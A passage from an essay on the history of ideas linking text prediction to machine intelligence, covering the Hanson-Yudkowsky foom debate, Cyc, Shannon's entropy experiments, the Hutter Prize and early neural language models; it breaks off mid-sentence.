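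Base models are a good counterexample. Training reduces their loss, but they need not pursue any goal when they run. Their abilities are still easy to observe in how they continue texts, and have practical consequences once post-training builds on them.

This definition made a mind's origin irrelevant to its intelligence, because Υ depends only on what an agent does, whether engineers designed it, evolution produced it or somebody copied it from a brain. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, similarly separated intelligence from goals. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

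Bostrom thought a mind's origins could help predict what it would want. For example, a copied human brain might inherit the original person's motives, although copying or later improvements could corrupt them. But brain emulation was his only example of such inheritance. He did not discuss a machine that had picked up human habits of thought from human writing, which would have been a second example.

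### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about a space of possible minds in 1984, as Yampolskiy (2014) notes in *The Universe of Minds*. Yudkowsky used the idea to warn against assuming that AI would resemble people. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he pictured all human minds as a tiny dot inside a huge region of possible designs, and wrote that two AI designs might differ more than a person and a petunia do.

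His argument relies on counting. If a trillion bits are enough to describe a mind, there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion such minds. That gives a claim that all of them behave in some way that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does that many chances to be true. Bostrom made the same point using the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us but had nearly identical brains. He added that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values.

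The counting argument shows that an AI need not resemble a person, but it doesn't establish which minds engineers are likely to build, because they do not choose designs at random. Training a network to predict human writing strongly favours systems that can write as people do. Yudkowsky himself recommended working out what follows from how a particular mind is made. That was good advice, and it gives us reason to expect language models to at least behave in many human-like ways.

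Warnings against anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to other things, also made fluent conversation look like weak evidence of intelligence. Bostrom mentioned ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, as a very unintelligent system that people might credit with a mind. Legg and Hutter reported a common criticism of Turing's test, that it measures how human a machine is rather than how intelligent. Yudkowsky compared the test to saying that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane.

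Imitation did help with language models. When developers trained a network to imitate human writing in detail, it gained much of the ability behind that writing. The network need not work like a brain to do this. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still warns against thinking of AI as either a person or a simple machine, and says it works in a "new, weird way". An AI that works this way can still behave like a human, and language models behave much more like humans than the early warnings led readers to expect.

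### Trying the measure on a base model

Calculating a base model's optimisation power requires a preference ordering, such as one that favours text people would be likely to write. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens to choose from and always picks one of the four most likely. Each choice then hits a target of 4 in 50,000, which is about 13.6 bits, so a hundred tokens give about 1,360 bits. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) assigns 20 bits to hitting a one-in-a-million target. The model would score about 1,360 bits for any fluent hundred-token paragraph, even if everything in it were false.

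The model could also be judged by the goals of the people in the text. In the record of a chess game, however, it supplies the moves for both White and Black, who want opposite results. If the record begins by naming two beginners, the model has to make beginners' mistakes to predict it well. A low score for winning would then be weak evidence of how much chess the model knows.

The user's preferences would work better for a model that answers questions, but a base model does not reliably answer them. Υ is hard to apply to a base model for the same reason. Someone could write out a history of observations, actions and rewards and let the model continue it. The model might act well after a record of a skilled agent and badly after a record of a clumsy one, so the same network would have many different scores.

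In a 2008 comment on *Optimization*, Hanson raised the general problem that any behaviour could be optimal for some set of preferences unless one restricted which preferences to consider, although he thought this caused little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky answered that useful preferences make predictions possible, and that most optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them. A base model mostly fails this test because its apparent goals change with every text. A shorter description is that the model continues text as its writers might have done, which is also the starting point for viewing it as a simulator.

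### What the definitions still do well

The definitions work much better after post-training, because once developers have trained a model to complete tasks, there is a reasonably stable goal to measure it against. Reinforcement learning uses the same arrangement of actions, observations and rewards as Legg and Hutter's definition. Developers also test agents on many kinds of task and combine the scores, which is a rough version of Υ with tasks chosen by people.

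Such definitions also avoid an unhelpful argument about whether a machine is "really" intelligent. Yudkowsky pointed out that if an AI's plan killed everyone, it would not matter whether somebody had called the AI merely mechanical. A system's power to bring about particular outcomes is still a better guide to how dangerous it is than how human it sounds.

Predicting and acting have also remained distinct abilities, so Legg and Hutter were partly right to doubt that a good text compressor would easily become a general AI. Prediction supplied far more of the necessary knowledge and skill than their theory suggested, but the models still needed further training before they could reliably pursue a goal.

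## Did Hanson or Yudkowsky come closer on the value of human knowledge?

Legg and Hutter's formula gave human knowledge no special role. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI would need it, in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Of the early texts, it came closest to addressing what a machine could gain from existing human knowledge.

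Yudkowsky thought that one AI would probably improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else, a sudden takeoff that he and Hanson called "foom". Hanson expected growth to spread across many AI systems, companies and people who traded with one another. Human knowledge mattered to this dispute because whole societies build it up slowly. One laboratory might race ahead alone if a good design was enough, but would find that hard if its AI needed a great deal of human knowledge.

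### Eurisko and Cyc

Both men drew lessons from the work of Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher. Around 1980 Lenat built Eurisko, a program that looked for new ideas by applying rules of thumb. One rule was to try a narrower version of anything that usually failed but occasionally worked. Eurisko stored its rules in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so it could apply them to one another and change how it searched. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982.

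Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Eurisko's creator, Lenat, had instead concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing it in.

Cyc stores facts as links between concepts. To record that Bob works as an engineer, someone connects "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". A separate program, the inference engine, draws conclusions from these facts. If Cyc also records that engineers are people and that people sleep, the engine can infer that Bob sleeps. By 2023 the company behind Cyc counted 25 million statements and 40,000 relations. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to ask questions, read and learn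 without help. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha joked that the initials of architecture, implementation and representation spell "AIR", and that sooner or later somebody had to supply the content.

### Content against architecture

Hanson found Lenat's lesson plausible. He thought architecture was overrated and researchers wasted effort by starting every project from nothing. Cyc's collection of facts impressed him so much that he expected serious AI projects to import it. Cyc still held only a small part of common sense, so he did not predict quick success. But he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. He argued that nobody could build a working cell or a developed economy that way either, because complex systems need a lot of good content as well as good structure.

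Yudkowsky considered nearly everything in Cyc "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing all the English names in a system with random symbols and seeing what it could still do, a version of the test he had used in 2002, when he imagined renaming "hamburger" and "chair". Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would know nothing about the real world, though it might still be able to count. He also pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He argued that people overlook the machinery that gives words their meaning because they cannot observe it in themselves.

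Hanson replied that conversation is also a kind of action. He thought the test was poor, because you could not converse either if somebody replaced every word you heard or spoke with a random symbol. He added that computers already did many things chimpanzees could not, and that answering encyclopaedia questions might be the best weak ability to develop first, though he wasn't sure.

How a language model does on the renaming test depends on when the words are renamed. It would learn just as much from text in which every word had been consistently renamed before training, because its tokens are arbitrary numbers. If the words were renamed after training, it would lose most of its ability to answer, as Hanson's speaker would.

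Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to the question of training data when they discussed babies. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing child gets raw data. Hanson answered that genes tell the child which patterns to expect, parents direct its attention to useful ones, and "of course we just tell them lots of stuff too". By content he meant anything that helps a mind direct its attention well, not just facts about capital cities. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with less built in at the start. Hanson thought a few good principles of reasoning would not get an AI very far, and that it would have to inherit much of what people had already worked out.

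When they returned to the point in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that people outcompete other animals because the human brain can create content that other animals' brains cannot, so the architecture comes first. Hanson imagined a group of people with somewhat better brains, left in a forest without any of our culture, and expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them easily.

### Hand-coding and human writing

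*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the debate's predictions, asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened afterwards. It put Hanson slightly ahead. The review worded every claim so that Yudkowsky was for it and Hanson against:

| Claim | Who was closer, according to the review |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky |
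| AI systems will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| An AI can do without most human content | Undecided |
| A few insights will be enough | Depends on the meaning |

The verdict on Cyc is the best supported of these. Leading AI systems do not import its facts, and by 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. More specifically, Hanson had expected AI systems that could use Cyc to be feasible "well before" systems that could use ordinary human writing. Zack M. Davis quoted this prediction in a discussion below *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), an essay critical of Yudkowsky's statements about his own foresight.

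The opposite happened. Hanson's order was a reasonable guess, because Cyc's entries are precise and consistent, unlike ordinary prose. But there is vastly more prose, and it includes arguments, jokes, half-finished calculations and much else that nobody would think to enter as a fact. A network that adjusts its weights slightly after every prediction can also tolerate a lot of error and ambiguity in its training text, whereas a contradiction can cause serious trouble for a system that reasons by strict logic.

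The review's author thought neither man had stated his view on human content clearly enough to be credited with being right. Yudkowsky had a good example in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for the video game *StarCraft II*, which is far less orderly than Go, began by imitating human players.

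One reply to the review argued that Hanson was closer, because the most useful AI systems relied heavily on imitating human experts. This seems right about the route to general ability. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own training data by playing against itself. Nobody found a comparable game that teaches a machine subjects as varied as law, cooking and French. Reinforcement learning has since taken language models beyond imitation in some fields, but only after pretraining on human writing.

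### Computing power

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. He thought the missing piece was an understanding of how intelligence works. When he described being asked whether he was using neural networks, he gave his answer as "I think emphatically not".

In the same post he listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to raise enough money for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. The others were to wait for the Internet to become intelligent, to type in common-sense facts, to copy a brain, and to repeat evolution. He granted that the last two would work eventually. He didn't grant this for the neural network proposal, which was the closest of the five to what companies later did,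 although he didn't mention human writing in it.

Hanson wrote less about hardware, but he argued after the 2011 debate that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to use old methods "more vigorously". The review treats AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, as a clear example. Its main techniques already existed, but its designers ran them on graphics cards, which let them train a much larger network than before in about a week.

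Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagreed about how far this favours Hanson. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a description of the transformer than from a shipment of modern chips. Another noted that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became 44 times as efficient by one measure, while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. A third objected that the figure of 44 counts only arithmetic operations, and that reducing operations does not necessarily reduce time by the same factor.

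Better algorithms have certainly mattered, and they also determine how much extra computing power helps. The idea that computing power was never a serious obstacle is harder to defend. Yudkowsky's estimate was about running a finished mind, and small language models do now run on laptops. But training language models has taken far more computing power than any desktop computer of 2008 could supply.

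### How many insights?

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten important insights separated existing AI from a machine that could take off. Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small improvements from a large community. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to about a thousand computer professionals. He understood long before most people what computers could do for a team's productivity, but his own team never became dramatically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

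The review leaned towards Hanson here, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many small ways. A reply objected that the transformer is a simple idea and that GPT-4 seemed to be mostly GPT-3 with much more computing power and a lot of engineering. Both could be true. A few ideas explain most of how a language model works, but making one work well at a large scale takes many people and attention to many details. Yudkowsky was closer about how simple the central design could be, and Hanson about how much work it would take to get results.

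Commenters on Jotto999's essay had a similar argument about team size. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that AI projects already cost billions of dollars, so a group of nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

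### Sharing what a system has learned

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to find it hard to trade knowledge. If two of them saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Differences in their designs would make trading knowledge even harder. He thought it would usually be easier for a new system to learn everything again from the same examples, especially as computing became cheaper.

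Hanson answered that new technologies often begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a standard. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. He expected sharing to become much easier once AI developers had agreed on a common approach.

Developers settled on neural networks and largely on the transformer, so an improvement for one kind of task often helps with others. The review also pointed out that engineers can connect a language model to an image model, or reuse part of one network in another. Several replies still sided with Yudkowsky on this claim. Averaging the weights of two language models, for instance, works only if they started from the same weights and shared the early part of their training. Companies that want a substantially new model usually train it from scratch.

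Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly discussing different things. Hanson was right that designs would converge and improvements would spread. Yudkowsky was closer about the contents of separately trained networks, which are still hard to combine directly. But models can exchange a great deal in writing, and developers often train one model on text that another has produced. Yudkowsky had thought that two minds would need a language made specially for sharing knowledge, but English has turned out to serve much of that purpose.

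### Who came closer overall?

Christiano gave Hanson the advantage on large projects and investment, but thought Yudkowsky was unusually good on whether engineers would build general systems or a separate one for each field. Yudkowsky had written that a machine that could do biological research like a person could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can make other things. Across the 2008 disagreements as a whole, Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had held up better.

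He particularly criticised a forecast in which Hanson put human-level AI about 300 years away. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had answered 5 per cent, which at a steady pace would mean 400 years for the whole distance. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used, and it got nine right.

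Jotto999 objected to treating any of this as a forecasting record. Neither man had given probabilities for clearly defined events, so a reader can usually find an interpretation that favours either of them. The review shows the same problem, since its author thought the result could be anything from a rough tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how the topics are weighted.

Hanson came closer on the narrow question of human content, although language models only partly fit his position. Whether they refute his "pure fantasy" remark depends on what counts as raw data. A web page is raw in that nobody has to label it or translate it into logic before training, but people have already done the observing, reasoning and explaining that went into it. Hanson was right that an AI would have to inherit this work, though he expected that somebody would first have to organise it by hand, which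 proved unnecessary.

Yudkowsky was right about hand-coding knowledge, and he expected developers to share data and let each system do its own learning. He did not expect human writing to be the data that mattered most, because he thought a good enough architecture would produce its own knowledge. The architecture that succeeded was simpler than the one he had designed and required no theory of intelligence to build, but it needed far more human content than he expected.

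## Who linked text prediction to intelligence before 2015?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about human content in 2008, a small contest was already offering money for better predictions of Wikipedia's text. Its organisers believed that a program could predict human writing extremely well only if it understood the writing. The idea goes back to a 1951 experiment, and researchers returned to it several times over the next sixty years. But most of them treated prediction as a way to measure intelligence or as a component for some other program.

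### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to know how much information a letter of English carries. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Real English is more predictable, but the frequency tables of his day covered only single letters, pairs, triples and whole words. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used a person's predictions instead, because anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows a great deal about its statistics.

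In Shannon's experiment, a participant guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the correct letter after each guess. In one passage, 89 of 129 guesses were right. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In another version, the participant kept guessing until they found the letter, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. For his main results, he used 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the participant could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

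These counts give a range for the information per letter, because they show which letter seemed most likely but not by how much. Suppose somebody finds 80 per cent of letters on the first guess, 10 per cent on the second and 10 per cent on the third. Shannon's two limits are:

- **Upper limit:** −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of letters found on guess i. Here it is about 0.92 bits.
- **Lower limit:** Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. Here it is about 0.48 bits.

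Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, given 100 letters of context. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that he tested only one person. Still, "about one bit per letter" became the usual figure for how well people predict English.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

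Shannon also wrote out a passage with a dash in place of every letter that the participant had guessed correctly. This removed most of the letters without losing any information, because a hypothetical twin who always made the same guesses as the participant could recover the passage by guessing at every dash and copying the remaining letters. Two copies of the same computer program can fill the roles of participant and twin, since they make exactly the same predictions.

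Arithmetic coding, a later method, uses the predicted probabilities as well as the best guess:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Divide it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities.
3. Keep the part that belongs to the symbol that actually came next, and divide that part in the same way.
4. At the end of the text, write down a short binary fraction that lies inside the remaining interval.

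A second copy of the predictor can divide the interval in the same way and read the text back from the fraction. Each symbol multiplies the interval's width by the symbol's predicted probability, p, which adds −log₂ p bits to the ideal code length. Language model training uses the same quantity as the loss for each symbol. *tufazip* (He, 2026), an account of a program that compresses Wikipedia, explains that the total loss on a text is exactly its ideal compressed length.

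An ordinary text file uses eight bits per character, so a billion characters take up a gigabyte. With a predictor that needs only one bit per character, they would fit into 125 megabytes, and at Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 bits, into 75 megabytes.

Shannon showed that a good predictor of English is also a good compressor of it. He was measuring a property of the language and did not discuss machine intelligence in his paper.

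### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, which Hutter later built into AIXI, describes the best possible predictor for any data. The predictor considers every program that fits the data so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). The probability it assigns to a symbol coming next is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that output that symbol next.

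Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 13 bits that continues with a 0. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 8/9.

Solomonoff also proved that this predictor learns quickly. For a sequence of ones and zeros from a random process that a K-bit program can describe, the predictor's expected squared errors total at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence. After a limited amount of error, it predicts nearly as well as if it had known the process from the start.

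The theory also ties prediction to understanding. Marcus Hutter gives the example of a sequence of 1,000 digits that looks random. Someone who recognises them as digits of π can replace them all with a short program and predict the next digit.

Like AIXI, this ideal predictor cannot run on any real computer. Solomonoff applied the theory to language by working out how to choose a grammar that fits a set of sample sentences. But he had no practical method for learning from a library of text, and no particular reason to prefer human writing to other data.

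### Compression as a test of intelligence

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matt Mahoney, then a doctoral student in Florida, proposed replacing Turing's conversation test with a measure of how small a file a program could compress text into. He argued that filling the gap in "Roses are ___" takes much the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?". He thought perfect compression was harder than passing Turing's test, because a machine might fool a judge by always giving the most common answer, but the best compression requires the right probability for every answer, including rare ones.

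Mahoney tested seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and a Thomas Hardy novel. The best needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice* and 1.94 for the Hardy novel, well above Shannon's upper limit for people. He then damaged the Hardy text by swapping letters within words, swapping words, or swapping phrases. Breaking up a pattern makes a text harder to compress only if the program was using that pattern. The better programs generally lost more compression, which suggests that they were using some patterns of grammar and meaning as well as spelling.

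Mahoney's later *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* described how a text predictor could hold a conversation. It gives the probability of an answer a to a question q as P(qa)/P(q), the probability of the question followed by the answer divided by the probability of the question alone. If a model gives the question a probability of 10 in a billion, and the question followed by "green" a probability of 6 in a billion, then "green" has a 60 per cent chance of being the answer. A base model can answer questions in essentially this way. Mahoney had the formula by 2009.

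He was less sure how to get such a model. He rejected hand-coded knowledge, citing Cyc as a failure, and expected programs that learned from the text to do better. But he called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, and he wrote that it was "not known" whether his benchmark would lead to AI.

Mahoney also underestimated how much text AI would need. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a page about his doctoral work, he suggested that the AI problem was "close to being solved" and would need between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training data. GPT-2 later used about four times the larger figure and was still far from human ability. In his *Rationale* he argued against using much more than a gigabyte, because he thought a program with a collection as large as Google's could simply count how often each sentence occurred, which would produce worse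 models of language. That worry was reasonable for programs that count, but most long sentences never occur twice even in an enormous collection, so a good predictor still has to generalise.

### The Hutter Prize

In 2005 James Bowery proposed the C-Prize, a prize for compressing human knowledge, and discussed it with Mahoney on an internet newsgroup (Bowery and Mahoney, 2005). Hutter agreed to pay for it, and it started in 2006 as the Hutter Prize. Contestants first had to compress 100 million characters of Wikipedia, which rose to a billion in 2020.

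Hutter Prize contestants submit a compressor and an archive that unpacks itself into the original file. The score is the combined size of the two, so hiding the text inside the program doesn't improve it. The programs can run for about 50 hours on the current test machine, with 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics cards. An entry that beats the record by at least 1 per cent earns the same percentage of €500,000.

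Hutter reasoned that compression requires a program to find regularities, and that Wikipedia contains a broad sample of human knowledge. The prize's stated aim was to encourage intelligent compressors "as a path to AGI". In its answers to common questions, the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* also defends the use of text alone. Hutter thought it plausible that a machine could learn from text anything it could demonstrate in text, and pointed to the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller. This argument is close to a direct reply to Yudkowsky's example of the renamed hamburger.

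Progress has been steady but slow, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*:

| Date | Characters in the file | Compressed size | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006, before the prize | 100 million | 18.3 MB | 1.47 |
| May 2007 | 100 million | 16.5 MB | 1.32 |
| May 2009 | 100 million | 15.9 MB | 1.28 |
| November 2017 | 100 million | 15.3 MB | 1.22 |
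| July 2019, before the larger prize | 1 billion | 116.7 MB | 0.93 |
| September 2024 | 1 billion | 110.8 MB | 0.89 |

The 2024 record belongs to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, who won €7,950 for an improvement of 1.59 per cent.

After the 2007 record, Baldrson wrote on the technology site Slashdot, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, that compression had come within 1 per cent of the threshold for artificial intelligence, meaning Shannon's 1.3 bits. The next winning program passed that threshold in 2009 but still couldn't answer a question. The comparison was poor because Shannon's figure was an upper limit, from one person guessing text without capitals or punctuation, whereas about a quarter of the Wikipedia file is tables, links and other formatting. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney had already noted that a 1996 language model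 reached 1.22 bits, and that the uncertainty was about how well people would do.

In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether better compressors are learning grammar, meaning "or just formatting", and whether a better score indicates more intelligence. A score in bits can't settle this because most of the easy compression comes from spelling and common phrases, so a program that has begun to follow an argument may improve its score by only a tiny amount.

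*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website gwern.net, argues that the prize had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI because it counts the size of the program as part of the compressed size. A language model that takes up an extra terabyte and saves 0.01 bits per character would need to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its own size, and the prize uses only one gigabyte. The rule therefore excluded training a large network on a lot of other text and submitting the result, which is roughly what pretraining does.

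A neural network can avoid most of this penalty by starting untrained and learning as it compresses, since the unpacking program can repeat the same learning. Such networks have been too slow for the prize, but Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* has looser rules. There, Tommy He used tufazip, which predicts with a transformer, to compress the billion characters to 105.4 megabytes, or 0.84 bits per character. It was the second-best entry when he submitted it in September 2026. However, *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that a dozen programs combining several methods can now beat it. Tufazip needs two powerful graphics processors and about a week.

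Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, remarked that prize winners had been predicting the next token since 2006, long before it "was cool". The winners did use that method, but the contest rewarded compressing a single file as much as possible, and its rules discouraged the large networks and text collections that turned out to matter.

### Neural networks that predicted text

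Other researchers trained neural networks to predict text for more practical reasons, or to study the mind. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman published an influential example in 1990. He trained a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state and updates it after every word, to predict the next word in thousands of very short sentences made from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman did not label the words by part of speech, but when he examined the network's internal states, those for nouns and verbs had separated, and the nouns had split further into living and non-living things. This showed on a tiny scale that a network can learn such categories by predicting text. Elman wanted to understand how a mind might represent time and find structure in language, and he did not offer the network as a plan for general AI.

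Computers were far too slow to try text prediction on a large scale. In *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, Mahoney describes an early neural compressor that took days to train on 10 to 20 kilobytes of text. At two days per 20 kilobytes, training on the first Hutter Prize file would have taken 27 years.

In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues at the University of Montreal addressed a weakness of programs that count word sequences, which learn nothing about sequences they have not seen. Bengio's network gave every word a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusted the vectors while it learned to predict the next word. Words that occur in similar places ended up with similar vectors, so training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom could raise the probability the network gave to one about a dog running in a room. The network predicted text better than the best counting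 methods of the time. Bengio and his colleagues presented it as a better language model for uses such as speech recognition and translation.

The most striking early results came from Toronto. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to predict Wikipedia one character at a time. It had 4.9 million adjustable weights, and training took about five days on eight graphics cards. They gave it the opening "The meaning of life is", ran it fewer than ten times, and chose the most intriguing result. It began:

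> The meaning of life is the tradition of the ancient human reproduction

A little later it continued:

> In 1996 the primary rapford undergoes an effort that the reserve conditioning

The network had learned to spell from single characters, and its grammar was often sound for several words in a row, though a reader in 2011 could fairly have called this text nonsense. Even "rapford" looks like an English word. The network also usually closed brackets that it had opened 30 characters earlier. Given "(ABC et al", a second network trained on machine learning papers continued as a bracketed citation would, even though that string appeared nowhere in its training text.

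On the usual measure, the Wikipedia network needed 1.60 bits per character, which was worse than the 1.51 for PAQ, the family of compressors that Mahoney had started and that prize winners built on. PAQ mixes the predictions of many small models, most of which look for exact matches with earlier text, and it could not keep track of brackets as the network could. This was the network's most promising ability, but the total number of bits did not show it. With ten times as much text, the network's score improved only to 1.55, and Sutskever and colleagues concluded that a network of this size had already learned most of what it could.

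"Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks" (2011) cited Hutter for the idea that compressing text to the limit requires something equivalent to intelligence, but introduced it with "More speculatively". The paper also suggested that "brute force alone" might be enough for much better results if somebody could train a network with billions of connections. That remark was about better language models, but it was still one of the most accurate made before 2015 about how progress would come.

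Geoffrey Hinton discussed the same work in a 2012 online lecture, *Learning to predict the next character using HF*. He had tested the network with an invented verb, "thrunge": the most likely next character was an "s" after "Sheila thrunge" and a space after "People thrunge", so the network had learned something about singular and plural verbs. Hinton joked that it was beginning to understand the meaning of life, then added that this was probably "wild over-interpretation". He did predict that recurrent networks would be very hard to beat, because they gained more than other methods from larger data sets and faster computers. He was right about neural networks, although transformers later replaced recurrent ones.

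In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a much faster way to learn word vectors by predicting words from their neighbours. In its best-known result, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". Word2vec convinced many researchers that learning from raw text was valuable, but they mostly used the vectors as inputs to programs built for particular tasks.

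The same year, in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves produced text and realistic handwriting "simply by predicting one data point at a time". In 2014, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained a network to translate a sentence by predicting the translation word by word. Using the network to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from an older statistical system raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 33.3 to 36.5. By the end of that year, prediction was useful for translation, but the network needed pairs of translated sentences to learn from and could only translate.

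Somebody did infer soon afterwards that text generation could lead to general AI. In June 2015 they posted a link on LessWrong to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, an essay about character-level networks, and commented that the latest success implied "strong AI may be near". Sutskever co-founded OpenAI that December and was its chief scientist when it built the first GPT models.

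### Learning to be like people

A few writers on AI risk expected AI to resemble people because it would learn from them.

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong, proposed in 2010 that developers raise AI systems in a closed virtual world, where they would grow up believing they were human. The systems would have a childhood, like Turing's machine, and live in a virtual world, as in Yudkowsky's plan, but Cannell wanted the result to think like a person. In June 2015, just after the cut-off used here, he argued more fully that the brain is mostly a general learning system, that its abilities come largely from experience and culture, and that AI would probably work in a similar way. This was a much better guide to language models than the view that AI needed many specially designed parts, but it did not include the idea that a machine could learn so much of human culture by predicting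 text, without a body or a childhood.

In 2012, Paul Christiano proposed a way to specify an AI's goals that relied on predicting a human. He suggested collecting a great deal of data about one person and using something like Solomonoff's theory to find a model that predicts the data. The model would then define what the person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. A language model provides something close to a predictor that gives a human's answers, but Christiano wanted a mathematical definition that a powerful AI could use, and he didn't expect anyone to compute it directly.

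In December 2014 he described an AI that would choose each action by estimating how highly a human overseer would rate it. He assumed a capable learning system and asked how to make it safe. The proposal anticipated the use of human ratings in post-training, which he later helped to develop. His essays on having AI directly imitate people date from 2015, and his argument that AGI might come from existing techniques, without any new insight into intelligence, dates from 2016.

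## How does learning to predict text produce general ability?

A network predicts text better if it can reproduce some of the calculation, argument or planning behind the text. The network that Sutskever and his colleagues trained in 2011 could spell and close brackets, but almost nothing it wrote made sense. By 2020 a network trained on nearly the same task could add numbers, translate and answer questions.

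### From spelling to facts to procedures

In *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024), Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls next-word prediction "extreme multi-task learning". His example is a sentence about Joe Biden's first marriage. After "Biden married Neilia", predicting "Hunter" requires knowledge of a fact about the world, predicting the comma after it requires knowledge of punctuation, and predicting the "a" after that requires knowledge of grammar. The next word, "student", is close to impossible to guess. One page of text contains hundreds of these small tasks.

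A network learns some of them much earlier than others. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer about GPT-3, describes a likely order for a network that predicts single characters:

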